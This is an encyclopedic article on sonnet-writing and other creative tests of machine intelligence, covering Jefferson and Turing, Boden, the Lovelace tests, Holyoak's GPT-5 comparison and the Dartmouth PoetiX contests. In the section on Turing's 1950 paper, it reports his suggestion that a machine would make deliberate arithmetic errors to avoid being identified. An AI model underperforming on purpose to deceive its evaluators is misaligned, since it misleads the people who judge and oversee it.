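# Sonnets, Creative Tests and Prizes as Measures of Machine Intelligence

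## Where the sonnet test came from

A sonnet test is a test of machine intelligence in which the machine has to write a sonnet, a poem of fourteen lines with a regular metre and rhyme scheme. The idea came from a dispute in June 1949 between two men at the University of Manchester, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Alan Turing, though neither thought that a poem alone would settle whether a machine was intelligent. Only a few electronic computers were running at the time, and newspapers had begun to call them "electronic brains". Since then people have proposed stories, novels and pieces of music for the same purpose, and some have offered prize money.

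### Jefferson's oration and Turing's reply

On 9 June 1949 Jefferson gave the Lister Oration, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, titled "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Engineers at his university had recently built the first stored-program computer, and Turing was working with it. A year earlier the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published *Cybernetics*, which likened the logic of machines to human logic. In *Can machines think?*, a history of the controversy, Gonçalves reads the oration as an attack on the analogy that Turing and Wiener drew between computers and brains. Jefferson thought the analogy was both wrong and dangerous, because he feared it would serve certain political dogmas and weaken religious belief.

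In his most famous sentence, he said we could not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could produce a sonnet or concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than through a chance arrangement of symbols. The machine would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". He then listed feelings he believed no mechanism could have, including pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves (the glass switching tubes in early computers) fuse. He also ruled out merely signalling such feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance".

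Jefferson wanted a machine to write a poem, to write it because of something it felt, and to know that it had written it. A machine could write any number of good sonnets and still fail for lack of feeling or awareness, and a reader can inspect only the poem. People who remember Jefferson as saying that computers would never write poetry leave out feeling and awareness, the part he cared about.

Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, finds in the passage the belief that a rich inner life is expressed above all in art, which would explain why Jefferson chose a work of art and not a proof or a diagnosis. Jefferson's own argument was about language more broadly. He held that speech was the great leap from the highest animals to man, and he took from Descartes the example of the parrot, which repeats fragments of what people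 have taught it but never uses words to express thoughts of its own. A sonnet suits this argument because it is so unlike a parrot's repetition.

*The Times* reported the oration the next day, and Turing responded when its reporter called on the Manchester computing laboratory for comment. He said it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities, but he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field normally covered by the human intellect and eventually compete there as an equal. "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets," he said, though he found the comparison slightly unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". He added that the university's research would aim to find out how far a machine could think for itself. His biographer Andrew Hodges notes in *The Turing Test, 1950*, on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook,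 that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose.

People have never agreed on how seriously to take the remark about the second machine. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, which printed the oration two weeks later, said that Turing probably did not mean it "to be taken too seriously". Jefferson was still telling the story in 1960, in a postscript that Garrison, Morton and Norman quote in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. As he remembered it, Turing conceded that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but was sure that it would soon write one that another computer might enjoy. In the newspaper version, Turing makes no such concession and talks of years rather than "soon". The joke still has a serious point, which is that human poets write sonnets for human readers, out of human experience, so a test based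 on sonnets favours humans over machines.

Until then Turing had preferred chess as his example of a task for an intelligent machine. In a 1948 report he described an imitation test that used chess, and judged that learning languages would be more impressive but would depend too much on sense organs to be practical. In October 1949 he attended a seminar on minds and machines in Manchester's philosophy department, where one of his opponents was Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi thought a machine can play chess automatically because someone can specify the rules. Probably around Christmas, Turing read an offprint of Jefferson's oration and marked the passages about the sonnet and Descartes in pencil. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that these encounters led him to replace chess with conversation. The pencil marks are good evidence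 of Jefferson's influence. Polanyi's influence is more of an inference, and on the last page of his next paper Turing brought chess back as a promising place to start.

### Two sonnets in a paper of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is the origin of what people now call the Turing test. In it, Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the other player is a man, and most readers have since treated the game as a contest between a machine and a human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would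 play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Sonnets come up twice, first in a few sample questions near the start, where the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. "Count me out on this one," the witness answers. "I never could write poetry." The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he explains later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The interrogator then poses a chess problem, and the witness finds the checkmate.

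Refusing to write the sonnet does not count against the witness, because many people would refuse too, so a machine could pass Turing's test without writing any poetry. Turing says he does not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, and he seems to view poetry in much the same way.

The second sonnet appears in Turing's answer to Jefferson, whose sentence about feeling he quotes in full under the heading "The Argument from Consciousness". An examiner questions a witness about a sonnet the witness has supposedly written. The format is a viva voce, the spoken examination that universities use to find out whether a student understands something or has, in Turing's phrase, "learnt it parrot fashion". The phrase recalls Descartes's parrot, though Turing may not have intended the echo.

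The examiner starts with the first line, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan, and the phrase is in fact a syllable short. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner asks about Mr Pickwick, the hero of Dickens's first novel, and the witness agrees that he calls Christmas to mind, in a way. Christmas is a winter's day, the examiner points out, and suggests that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the examiner is serious, and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

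To give these answers, the witness needs an ear for metre and a sense of what counts as a compliment. It also has to know a character from another book and see that "a winter's day" doesn't mean Christmas, even though Christmas is literally a winter's day. None of this knowledge is in the poem. The line opens one of Shakespeare's best-known sonnets, so the examiner can't tell from the text whether the witness copied it from a book. Turing could use a borrowed line because the questioning was the test, and a machine that had merely stored the sonnet couldn't explain why "a spring day" wouldn't work as well.

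Turing dealt with the "easy contrivance" in the same way. He took Jefferson to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on at the right moments. If a machine kept up answers as good as these, Turing thought, Jefferson might still say that it was only signalling, but he could hardly call the contrivance easy. Turing argued that if Jefferson insisted on the feeling itself, he would have to accept that the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid this conclusion about each other through what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he wanted to extend that convention to a machine that earned it in conversation.

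This only partly answers Jefferson. The examination gives good grounds for believing that the witness understands its sonnet, but Jefferson had asked whether the writer felt anything while writing it, and a reply about scansion does little to show that. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that if a machine said it had toothache or enjoyed strawberries and cream, we would not give the words the weight they have from a person, and might suspect a gramophone record inside. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think. The psychologist and published poet Holyoak (*Human versus artificial creativity*, 2025), who sides with Jefferson, thinks that Turing dismissed Jefferson too casually and that the dispute remains unresolved.

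### Definition, requirement and evidence

Much of the later argument about machines and poems confuses three claims. They differ in strength, and what refutes one may not refute another.

Hardly anyone would explicitly define intelligence as the ability to write sonnets, since that would exclude most people, along with Turing's witness. Turing did not offer even his own game as a definition. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and saw no need for people to agree on one. He also allowed that a machine might do something that should be called thinking, yet lose the game because it was so unlike a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore describes success in the game as, for Turing, sufficient but not necessary for thinking.

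A weaker claim is that writing a sonnet *requires* intelligence. If so, a machine that wrote one would have proved its intelligence, and a machine that could not would have proved nothing either way. Jefferson's "not until" expresses the converse, since he made the heartfelt sonnet a precondition for equating machine and brain. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a task requires intelligence, and Turing's switched recording is one if the task is only to produce a sonnet. Counterexamples are harder to find for a whole conversation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up a stored reply to everything an interrogator might type. It would do well in the game, and few people would call it intelligent. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that Turing could have answered that nobody could build a large enough store, and that a machine that had one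 would need years to find each reply. But this shows only that such a machine is impractical, and someone who says "requires" is usually claiming more than that. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber writes that philosophers mostly agree that the test fails as a sufficient condition, yet if a machine really passed a full version of it, refusing to call the machine intelligent would look like "nothing but our orneriness".

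The discomfort eases if success is *evidence* of intelligence. Evidence can be strong without being proof, and probability theory gives a way to say how strong:

odds of intelligence after the sonnet = odds before × (chance that an intelligent system would produce it ÷ chance that an unintelligent one would)

If a machine may be playing back a recording, a sonnet is about as likely without intelligence as with it, so the fraction is close to 1 and the poem is almost no evidence of intelligence. The refusal to write about the Forth Bridge is weak evidence for a similar reason. Questioning can raise the fraction. If, to use invented figures, an intelligent author would handle the examiner's questions nine times in ten and a playback device once in a hundred, good answers multiply the odds of intelligence by ninety. An achievement that people take as evidence in this way is a *marker* of general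 intelligence, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

The fraction can also shrink with time, as people find new ways to get the result. In 1949 it was hard to imagine how a machine could write a passable new sonnet without something like understanding, but today it is much easier to describe a process that might do so.

### Language models, benchmarks and prizes

Most machine-written verse now comes from *language models*, programs that estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The model adds a likely word and repeats the process until the poem is finished. It begins as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. During *training*, another program runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Holyoak explains that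 a request that includes "write a poem" then makes the model more likely to produce sequences that resemble the poems in its training text, including their rhymes.

Language models can rhyme even though they write one word at a time, and Holyoak summarises research that partly explains how. Researchers who examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that at the line break, before it begins the second line of a couplet, the model already represents several words that would rhyme with the end of the first. Those candidates then steer the new line towards an ending that fits.

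*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or specialise. For example, extra training on the collected works of Walt Whitman or Emily Dickinson would make a model better at imitating that poet. Training matters when a sonnet is used as a marker of intelligence, because a large model's training text contains many sonnets and much commentary on them. It very probably also contains Turing's questions about the summer's day, with the answers.

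A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example would be a hundred set subjects for sonnets, with a panel marking each poem out of ten. It would reach *saturation* when its scores no longer distinguished the best systems, for instance because they all averaged 9.8. The systems might still differ greatly as poets, but the panel would need harder subjects or a longer scale to show it. A *prize-backed test* is a benchmark or contest that offers money or a named award for reaching a stated result, as a Dartmouth College contest for machine-written sonnets later did. The organizers must define that result beforehand in terms a judge can apply. Jefferson's condition would not work as a rule, because no judge can check whether a poem came from a feeling.

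## What counts as passing a creative test

Anyone who runs a contest for machine-written sonnets has to decide who will judge, what they will compare and which verdict counts as a win. These choices affect which poems pass, and people who disagree about whether a machine has "passed" often have different standards in mind.

### Four standards and one sonnet

Four standards come up repeatedly. The first three rely on a *blind test*, in which judges compare works without being told which ones a machine made.

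- Indistinguishability: judges in a blind test pick out the machine's poem no more often than they would by guessing.
- Preference: more judges in a blind test like the machine's poem than like the human poem beside it.
- Expert value: judges with professional training, again in a blind test, rate the poem at least as highly as work by accomplished human poets.
- Process: the poem came about in the right way. People disagree about what the right way is. Some ask only that the writer didn't copy, and others, like Jefferson, ask for a felt emotion.

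Suppose a language model writes a sonnet about an abandoned railway station, and a hundred lay judges (readers without professional training in poetry) each compare it with a published poet's sonnet on the same subject. Asked which one a machine wrote, 50 judges answer correctly, so the machine's sonnet meets the indistinguishability standard. Asked which one they prefer, 64 choose the machine's, so it meets the preference standard. Ten poets and editors then mark both sonnets out of ten. The machine's sonnet fails on expert value because it averages four and the poet's averages seven.

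Suppose someone then finds the first eight lines of the model's sonnet, almost word for word, in a magazine from 1887. The earlier verdicts stand because the judges assessed only the text, but the sonnet fails any process standard that rules out copying. If the model had instead written something much stranger, in a voice no person would use, every judge might have recognized it as machine-written while the experts rated it above the poet's sonnet. It would then have failed on indistinguishability and passed on expert value.

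The result also depends on the pass mark. Turing's forecast allowed the interrogator to be right up to 70 per cent of the time, but later interpreters set the mark at 50 per cent, according to Gajewska's *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025). If 60 of the hundred lay judges had identified the machine's sonnet, it would have passed at Turing's figure and probably failed at the later one.

Psychologists often measure creative value with the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate works independently and researchers rely on their agreement. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the technique to fiction. They wrote fourteen yes-or-no tests, which ten creative writers applied to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the language models of the time.

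### Boden's account and her criterion

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gave the study of machine creativity much of its vocabulary. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. She thinks P-creativity is what needs explaining, because everyone who makes a witty remark has it. She also warns against dismissing a program for falling short of Shakespeare, since nearly all people do too.

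Boden describes three ways that new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as something that knits up a ravelled sleeve. The image makes sense only to someone who knows that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them. Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space, as when a poet writes one more regular sonnet. Transformational creativity changes a rule that defines the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Combination comes most easily to people, but Boden expected it to be the hardest for a computer because it draws on so much knowledge of the world. She was writing before today's language models, which pick up a good deal of that knowledge in training.

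Boden concludes that identifying creativity takes social judgement as well as science, because value is part of the definition. Whether a computer could "really" be creative is, in her view, a philosophical question with no clear answer.

A test can avoid that question by looking only at the work. In Boden's version of the Turing test for art, a program passes if people cannot distinguish its work from a human's, see as much aesthetic value in it, or both. Boden (2010) judged in *The Turing test and artistic creativity* that programs had already passed "behaviourally", occasionally at a world-class level. Her examples include AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen that makes its own pictures, and Emmy, the composer David Cope's program for writing music in the style of Bach or Chopin.

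The main weakness of Boden's criterion is the "and/or". Meeting either half is enough, so a program can pass with work that everybody recognises as a machine's. Pease and Colton object to this in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*. They also object that the test leaves out questioning, which they consider the chief strength of Turing's game. One of Boden's own examples is the Mimetic Starfish, a projected image of a starfish that reacted to visitors' movements and shouts at London's Millennium Dome. Visitors admired it, so it passed by her criterion. But people conceived, designed and programmed the starfish, and Pease and Colton find nothing remotely imaginative in what the software did.

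They also don't think indistinguishability is the better half. Readers can often tell that a child wrote something, but nobody concludes from this that the child is uncreative.

Two small studies applied the criterion directly. *BACON* (Rodriguez Pascual, 2021), a paper by a high-school student, describes a program that imitates the American poet Robinson Jeffers. The 62 students and other adults who took part misattributed 41 per cent of the real Jeffers poems and 48 per cent of the imitations, and rated the two groups similarly for aesthetic quality, so the program passed both halves of the criterion. But it produced only fragments, which a person had to select and assemble into poems, and Rodriguez Pascual calls the output "somewhat crude".

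Gajewska tested the two halves separately, on pictures, with 46 master's students in cognitive or computer science. The students rated the machine's images as highly as the human ones, and in some conditions they identified the machine's images no better than chance. Most of the machine's images were ones that OpenAI, the company behind the image generator DALL-E 2, had chosen to post on social media. In both studies, then, a person had used their own taste to improve the machine's entry before any judge saw it. An organizer who wants to test the machine alone needs a rule about who may choose or edit the output.

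### The Lovelace Test and Lovelace 2.0

Turing's game rewards deception, and some critics regard this as a fundamental flaw. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued in 2001 that it had produced programs whose builders knew they were only playing tricks. Their alternative takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything". A machine passes the Lovelace Test if and only if it meets three conditions:

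- It produces an output, such as a story.
- It does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
- Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Readers don't judge the result. The conditions include no standard of quality, so the sonnet about the railway station could be terrible and still pass if the engineers couldn't explain it.

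Whether anything can pass the Lovelace Test depends on what counts as an explanation. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that the test is unbeatable because people who can build a machine could also, given enough time, explain what it does. Even if the machine learns, they could work out what data must have led to the output. On a looser reading, the test is too easy, because the engineers behind a language model can describe its training in general terms but usually can't explain why its sonnet turns to the sea in the ninth line. A pass on this reading might also be temporary, since the same sonnet would stop passing if the engineers later found better ways to inspect the model. *Creativity and Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, credits the Lovelace Test with several insights but calls it "rather abstract".

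Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a version that depends on an evaluator's judgment instead of the designer's inability to explain the work. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator names a type of work and a set of constraints, which can be anything expressible in ordinary language. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that its work is a genuine example of the type and meets every constraint. A human referee who knows the type of work can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's sample request is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

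The evaluator then keeps adding constraints. The first challenge might be a sonnet about an abandoned railway station. The second could forbid any mention of trains, and the third could also require the first letters of the lines to spell a name. Since the evaluator can invent any combination, a machine can't rely on finding a ready-made answer.

With several evaluators, Riedl's method also gives a score. Each evaluator stops at the first challenge the machine fails, and the score is the average of those numbers:

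score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of evaluators and n₁ is the number of the first challenge the machine fails with the first evaluator. If it fails three evaluators at their sixth, ninth and twelfth challenges, it scores (6 + 9 + 12) ÷ 3 = 9. Riedl describes this score as the mean number of challenges passed, but it is one higher than that mean, which is 8, because the formula also counts each failed challenge. This doesn't affect comparisons between machines.

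Riedl accepts that there is no threshold score at which anyone could declare a machine intelligent, and that measuring the difficulty of a set of constraints may need further work. Three conflicting constraints can be harder to satisfy than ten compatible ones. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the test takes a lot of human labour.

For a sonnet contest, though, the bigger drawback is that Riedl deliberately leaves out aesthetic judgement. The work only has to match what an unskilled person could do. So a high score is good evidence that a machine can understand and follow complicated instructions, but the poems it writes may all be dull.

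### Holyoak's poem and GPT-5's

Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, compared one of his own poems with one by GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. He recorded how his own poem came about. On 14 May 2025 he watched the last episode of *The Leopard*, a television series set in nineteenth-century Sicily, in which a dying prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness. Holyoak was 75, and his house in Pacific Palisades, California, had recently burned down along with most of the town. He had watched people in protective suits sift the ruins for valuables. Within a couple of minutes he had decided to write a poem called "The Sifter", about an old person searching through broken memories.

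Then he was stuck for three months. He likes to write in rhyme and metre, but he couldn't see how scattered memories would fit into such an orderly form. In July, on an island in Sweden, he watched sea grass swaying under the water, and over the next few weeks it reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated. This gave him the idea of alternating rhymed stanzas with short, unpunctuated fragments. One fragment uses the sea grass and the other recalls the first look his newborn son gave him. He finished the poem three and a half months after he began it.

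The next day he gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for an eighteen-line poem inspired by them. It started writing after about fifteen seconds and finished a few seconds later. The poem has four rhyming quatrains and a closing couplet, and two typical lines are "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." It passes by Riedl's rules because it has the right length and theme. Holyoak calls such coherent verse a remarkable achievement for a machine, but he calls the poem "altogether devoid of literary merit".

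Because he was hardly a neutral judge, he showed both poems without attribution to a senior poet, editor and critic and to an award-winning youth poet laureate. He asked them to compare the poems and identify the AI's, and both did so correctly. The younger expert found the machine's poem "pretty unoriginal and bland". The senior one thought it a closed system of platitudes with a single voice, and noticed that the speaker of "The Sifter" addresses himself and other people and looks at the physical world. Both remarked that the stanzas of "The Sifter" were more varied. GPT-5's poem therefore failed with these readers on indistinguishability and on expert value. Lay readers might have rated it higher, since larger experiments have found that they often prefer simple machine-written verse.

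Two correct answers are weak evidence that experts can reliably recognise such poems, because two experts who were guessing would both be right a quarter of the time. The result therefore favours reliable recognition over guessing by at most four to one. The test also used only one pair of poems. Asking a hundred more experts about the same pair would show more precisely how recognisable this GPT-5 poem is, but would reveal little about other poems by GPT-5.

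The comparison was also uneven. Holyoak had months to think and revise, while GPT-5 gave its first answer to a short prompt that didn't ask for anything ambitious. He accepts that better prompting or fine-tuning would improve the results. He also chose which of his own poems to use, and picked this one partly because such a specific prompt had inspired it.

The study is more valuable as a record of how one person wrote one poem. It relies on introspection, which Holyoak calls the most disreputable method in psychology. But he made notes as soon as he finished, and several of the events he describes have dates and places.

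### The argument from process

Holyoak's main argument, which doesn't depend on the experts, starts from the difference between a shoe and a footprint. A shoe is anything that protects a foot, however it came to exist, but a footprint has to come from a foot, so a perfect copy made with a trowel is a fake. He thinks excellent art is partly like the footprint, because it is excellent partly because a person made it to express something. That person chooses to make the work, decides what it should be, judges the result and draws on conscious experience throughout. He says a language model has no emotions to communicate and no self to express, so its art will always be fake, however good it looks. He limits the argument mostly to the arts, since nobody would turn down a cure for cancer because a machine had found it.

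Some philosophers argue for a similar position from the concept of creativity. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing counts as creative unless it came from the right kind of process, and in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* they describe real creativity as an expression of agency. On this view, Boden's criteria of novelty and value aren't enough to make something creative.

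People care where a work came from. Pease and Colton cite a poetry magazine reviewer who would have thought a poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it, and insightful if a man had. Cope found that many listeners wouldn't take Emmy's music seriously once they knew its origin, and in 2005 he destroyed the database behind it, partly for that reason. A blind test hides this information, which protects the machine from prejudice but also prevents the judges from applying a process standard.

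Readers can't tell from a poem how it was written. Holyoak concedes this when he reports the senior expert's remark that a human could have written GPT-5's poem, and when he allows that a suitably trained model might have produced "The Sifter". The most striking image of loss in his own poem is "last year's first snowflake", which sounds like a memory. But it never snows where he lives, and he came to the snowflake while looking for a rhyme in a rhyming dictionary. A reader who took the line as proof of experience would have been wrong, even though the poet is human.

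None of this refutes Holyoak, since a fake footprint is still fake even when nobody can tell. But his argument gives the judges of a contest nothing to score. His conclusion would be the same if both experts had picked the wrong poem, so their success doesn't support it. Comparing poems can't settle whether a poem's origin is part of its worth or whether language models really lack feelings and a self, and his conclusion depends on both.

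Judges could look for evidence beyond the work itself. Pease and Colton suggest asking an artist, human or machine, to show its best painting and explain why it is good, much as Turing's examiner asked about the summer's day. Researchers can also look inside a machine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Holyoak summarises, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 other models. When they altered a model's internal activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one couplet, "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

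Other models seem to work differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes models that begin the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme only near its end. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested small models by replacing their internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme shifted in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when the state was left alone. Two models could therefore write the same couplet even if one planned the rhyme from the start and the other found it at the last moment. Researchers can detect this difference, which readers can't see in the poem. These experiments don't measure whether either model had anything to express.

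## The Dartmouth sonnet prize

In 2015 Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, announced a prize for computer programs that could write sonnets well enough to pass for a person's. The contest, PoetiX, ran in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and no program passed. The college's Neukom Institute for Computational Science ran it as one of its Turing Tests in the Creative Arts, which also covered stories, music and, once, dancing. According to *Dartmouth contests showcase computer-generated creativity* (Ramer, 2015), the institute's director, the mathematician Dan Rockmore, got the idea in a spin class. The music helped him pedal at the right pace, and he was surprised to learn that the instructor chose the songs without software. He wondered whether a program could choose them.

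### Passing and winning

Entrants submitted a program that wrote sonnets. Under the 2016 rules, set out in Dartmouth's *PoetiX*, the organizers would type in a noun or noun phrase, such as "car keys" or "violin case". The program had to respond with a sonnet in iambic pentameter (lines of ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed) with a Shakespearean or Petrarchan rhyme scheme. It had 24 hours, an ordinary computer and no internet connection. It also had to be able to write an effectively unlimited number of different sonnets, which ruled out playing back a stored one. Each finalist's program would write for two prompts, and nobody would remove the bad results, unlike in the studies that applied Boden's criterion.

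A program passed, and earned its makers $5,000, if at least two of three judges thought a human had written one of its sonnets. The best program earned $3,000 whether or not it fooled any judges, and two runners-up could get $1,000 each. A team could therefore win PoetiX without passing, and the winners did so in all three years.

Two votes out of three was a low bar. If the judges had been unable to tell the difference and had each voted by coin toss, each sonnet would have had an even chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the four machine sonnets passed would have been 15 in 16. Rockmore's co-organizer was Michael Casey, a professor of music and computer science. In *Looking for art in artificial intelligence*, Casey and Rockmore (2016) described a winning entry as "statistically indistinguishable" from human work, but a pass under these rules would have shown much less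 than that.

### Ten sonnets in 2016

The organizers had expected dozens of entries in each category, according to Dartmouth's *Can Robot Artists Create Human-Quality Work?*, but PoetiX got two. They took the shortage as a sign of how hard the problem was. A small prize for a very specialised kind of program may also have discouraged entrants.

The judges were the Pulitzer Prize-winning author and *New Yorker* writer Louis Menand, the radio presenter Robert Siegel, and the philosopher and biographer Ray Monk. Each read ten sonnets, six by people and two by each of two computer programs. All three sorted all ten correctly, according to Dartmouth's *Competition Results* (2016).

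The chance of getting a perfect score by guessing depends on whether the judges knew how many sonnets were machine-made. A judge who knew there were exactly four would have 10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210 possible sets of answers to choose from, while a judge who didn't would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The second figure is probably the right one. The rules had judges rate each sonnet as human or computer, and MPR News' *Human or machine* (2016) describes the task in the same way. Neither mentions telling the judges how many of each to expect. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because three judges guessing independently would all get perfect scores about once in a billion attempts if they didn't know the split, and about once in nine million if they did.

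The judges could tell the machine sonnets from the human ones. But the four machine sonnets came from only two programs, so a judge who noticed one program's habits would have found its second sonnet easier to identify. The scores are strong evidence that these two programs were recognizable, but weak evidence about other programs.

The $3,000 went to Marjan Ghazvininejad, Xing Shi, Yejin Choi and Kevin Knight of the University of Southern California. Given the word "floor", their program began: "The dirty rusty wooden dresser drawer. / A couple million people wearing drawers". The first line's meter is regular. In the second line, "drawers" means underwear instead of furniture, and it provides a rhyme for "floors". Later lines mention an angel, a cup of coffee and "a pretty little sergeant". Siegel complained that the machine sonnets "didn't seem to be about anything", Rockmore told the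 Vermont newspaper Seven Days. Menand noticed uses of language that were "just a little off", as the Associated Press reported in *Dartmouth contest shows computers aren't such good poets* (2016).

The verse form would have been a poor guide to which sonnet a machine wrote. Digital Trends' *One of these poems was written by an AI* prints the "floor" sonnet beside two by people. One of those, by Kurtis Hessel, has hardly any full rhymes, so a reader who expected the machine to follow the form least closely would have picked his.

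Rockmore also pointed out that the judges "were hunting for machines". Readers who aren't looking for a machine-written poem can miss one. In 2011 Zachary Scholl, a Duke University undergraduate, got a poem written by a program into the university's literary magazine without telling the editors how he had made it, according to Duke Today's *Bard or Bot?* (2018).

### First places without a pass

For 2017 the organizers set the prize for passing at $2,000, and Dartmouth's *PoetiX 2017* added a requirement that judges find the sonnet related to its prompt. Charese Smiley and Hiroko Bretz of Thomson Reuters took first place. The Neukom Institute's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in the Creative Arts* (2017) lists them beside the words "Machine-generated sonnet indistinguishable from human poetry", which describe the category, not the judges' verdict. According to the same announcement,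 the only winning entry that convinced a majority of judges that year was a musical accompanist.

The 2018 rules, given in Dartmouth's *Literary Creative Turing Tests 2018*, offered a first prize of $1,000 but no separate sum for a pass, and did not require entrants to work from a noun. Rockmore had also begun to doubt that passing as human was the right test. He explained in Dartmouth's *New Turing Tests* (2017) that artists who work with computers had told him to ask whether a work was interesting, not merely whether it was like a human's. The organizers added LyriX, a category for short poems of any kind, and had its judges assess "artistry". In PoetiX, judges still had to decide whether a poem was by a human or a machine.

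A team of Duke undergraduates won the competition with a program that began as a class project. One of them, Peter Hase, admitted that, like Turing's witness, he could not write a sonnet himself. The program didn't pass either. A majority of the judges, who were trained readers of sonnets, labelled every case correctly. This result is slightly weaker than the perfect scores of 2016, since individual judges may have been wrong about some of the poems.

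### How the 2018 program wrote a sonnet

Verse machines are older than computers. In the 1830s and 1840s the English inventor John Clark built Eureka, a machine the size of a nightstand that produced gloomy Latin verse at a line a minute, for a shilling. *Can a Computer Really Write Poetry?* (Agnew, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) explains that hobbyists wrote many of the first computer poetry programs, which filled the gaps in handwritten templates with random words. The results sounded faintly poetic because a person had written the template, but they made little sense. Hafez, the 2016 prize winner, instead combined a language model trained on song lyrics with fixed rules for rhyme and metre.

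The Duke students built on Hafez. Benhardt, Hase and colleagues (2018), in *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?*, describe a *targeted system*, meaning one that people build or tune for the very test it takes. It works in this order:

1. Topic and rhyme. The program picks the seven pairs of rhyming words before anything else. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. The closeness of a word to the prompt is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair scores as high as the better of its two words. The program then draws pairs at random, favouring high scores, and after each draw it discards all other pairs with the same rhyme sound.
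2. Metre. It builds each line backwards from the rhyme word, using a pronouncing dictionary that marks syllables as stressed or unstressed, and considers only words that keep the alternation going. In "I see the secret of the sun and light", the word "light" fills the stressed tenth syllable, so the word before it has to end on an unstressed one, as "and" does.
3. Wording. A small language model estimates how probable each permitted word is. The program keeps several promising part-lines going at once, extends them all, drops the least probable, and finally picks at random from the ten best complete lines. The team trained separate models on Walt Whitman, on Keats's *Endymion* and on the *Hunger Games* novels, and each poem uses only one of them, for a consistent voice.
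4. Grammar. Handwritten rules block impossible sequences during the search, such as one pronoun directly after another ("he it"). The students compiled them by reading an earlier version's mistakes.
5. Commas. The program adds these last, in the likeliest places. Considering every word both with and without a comma during the search would have roughly doubled the work at each step.

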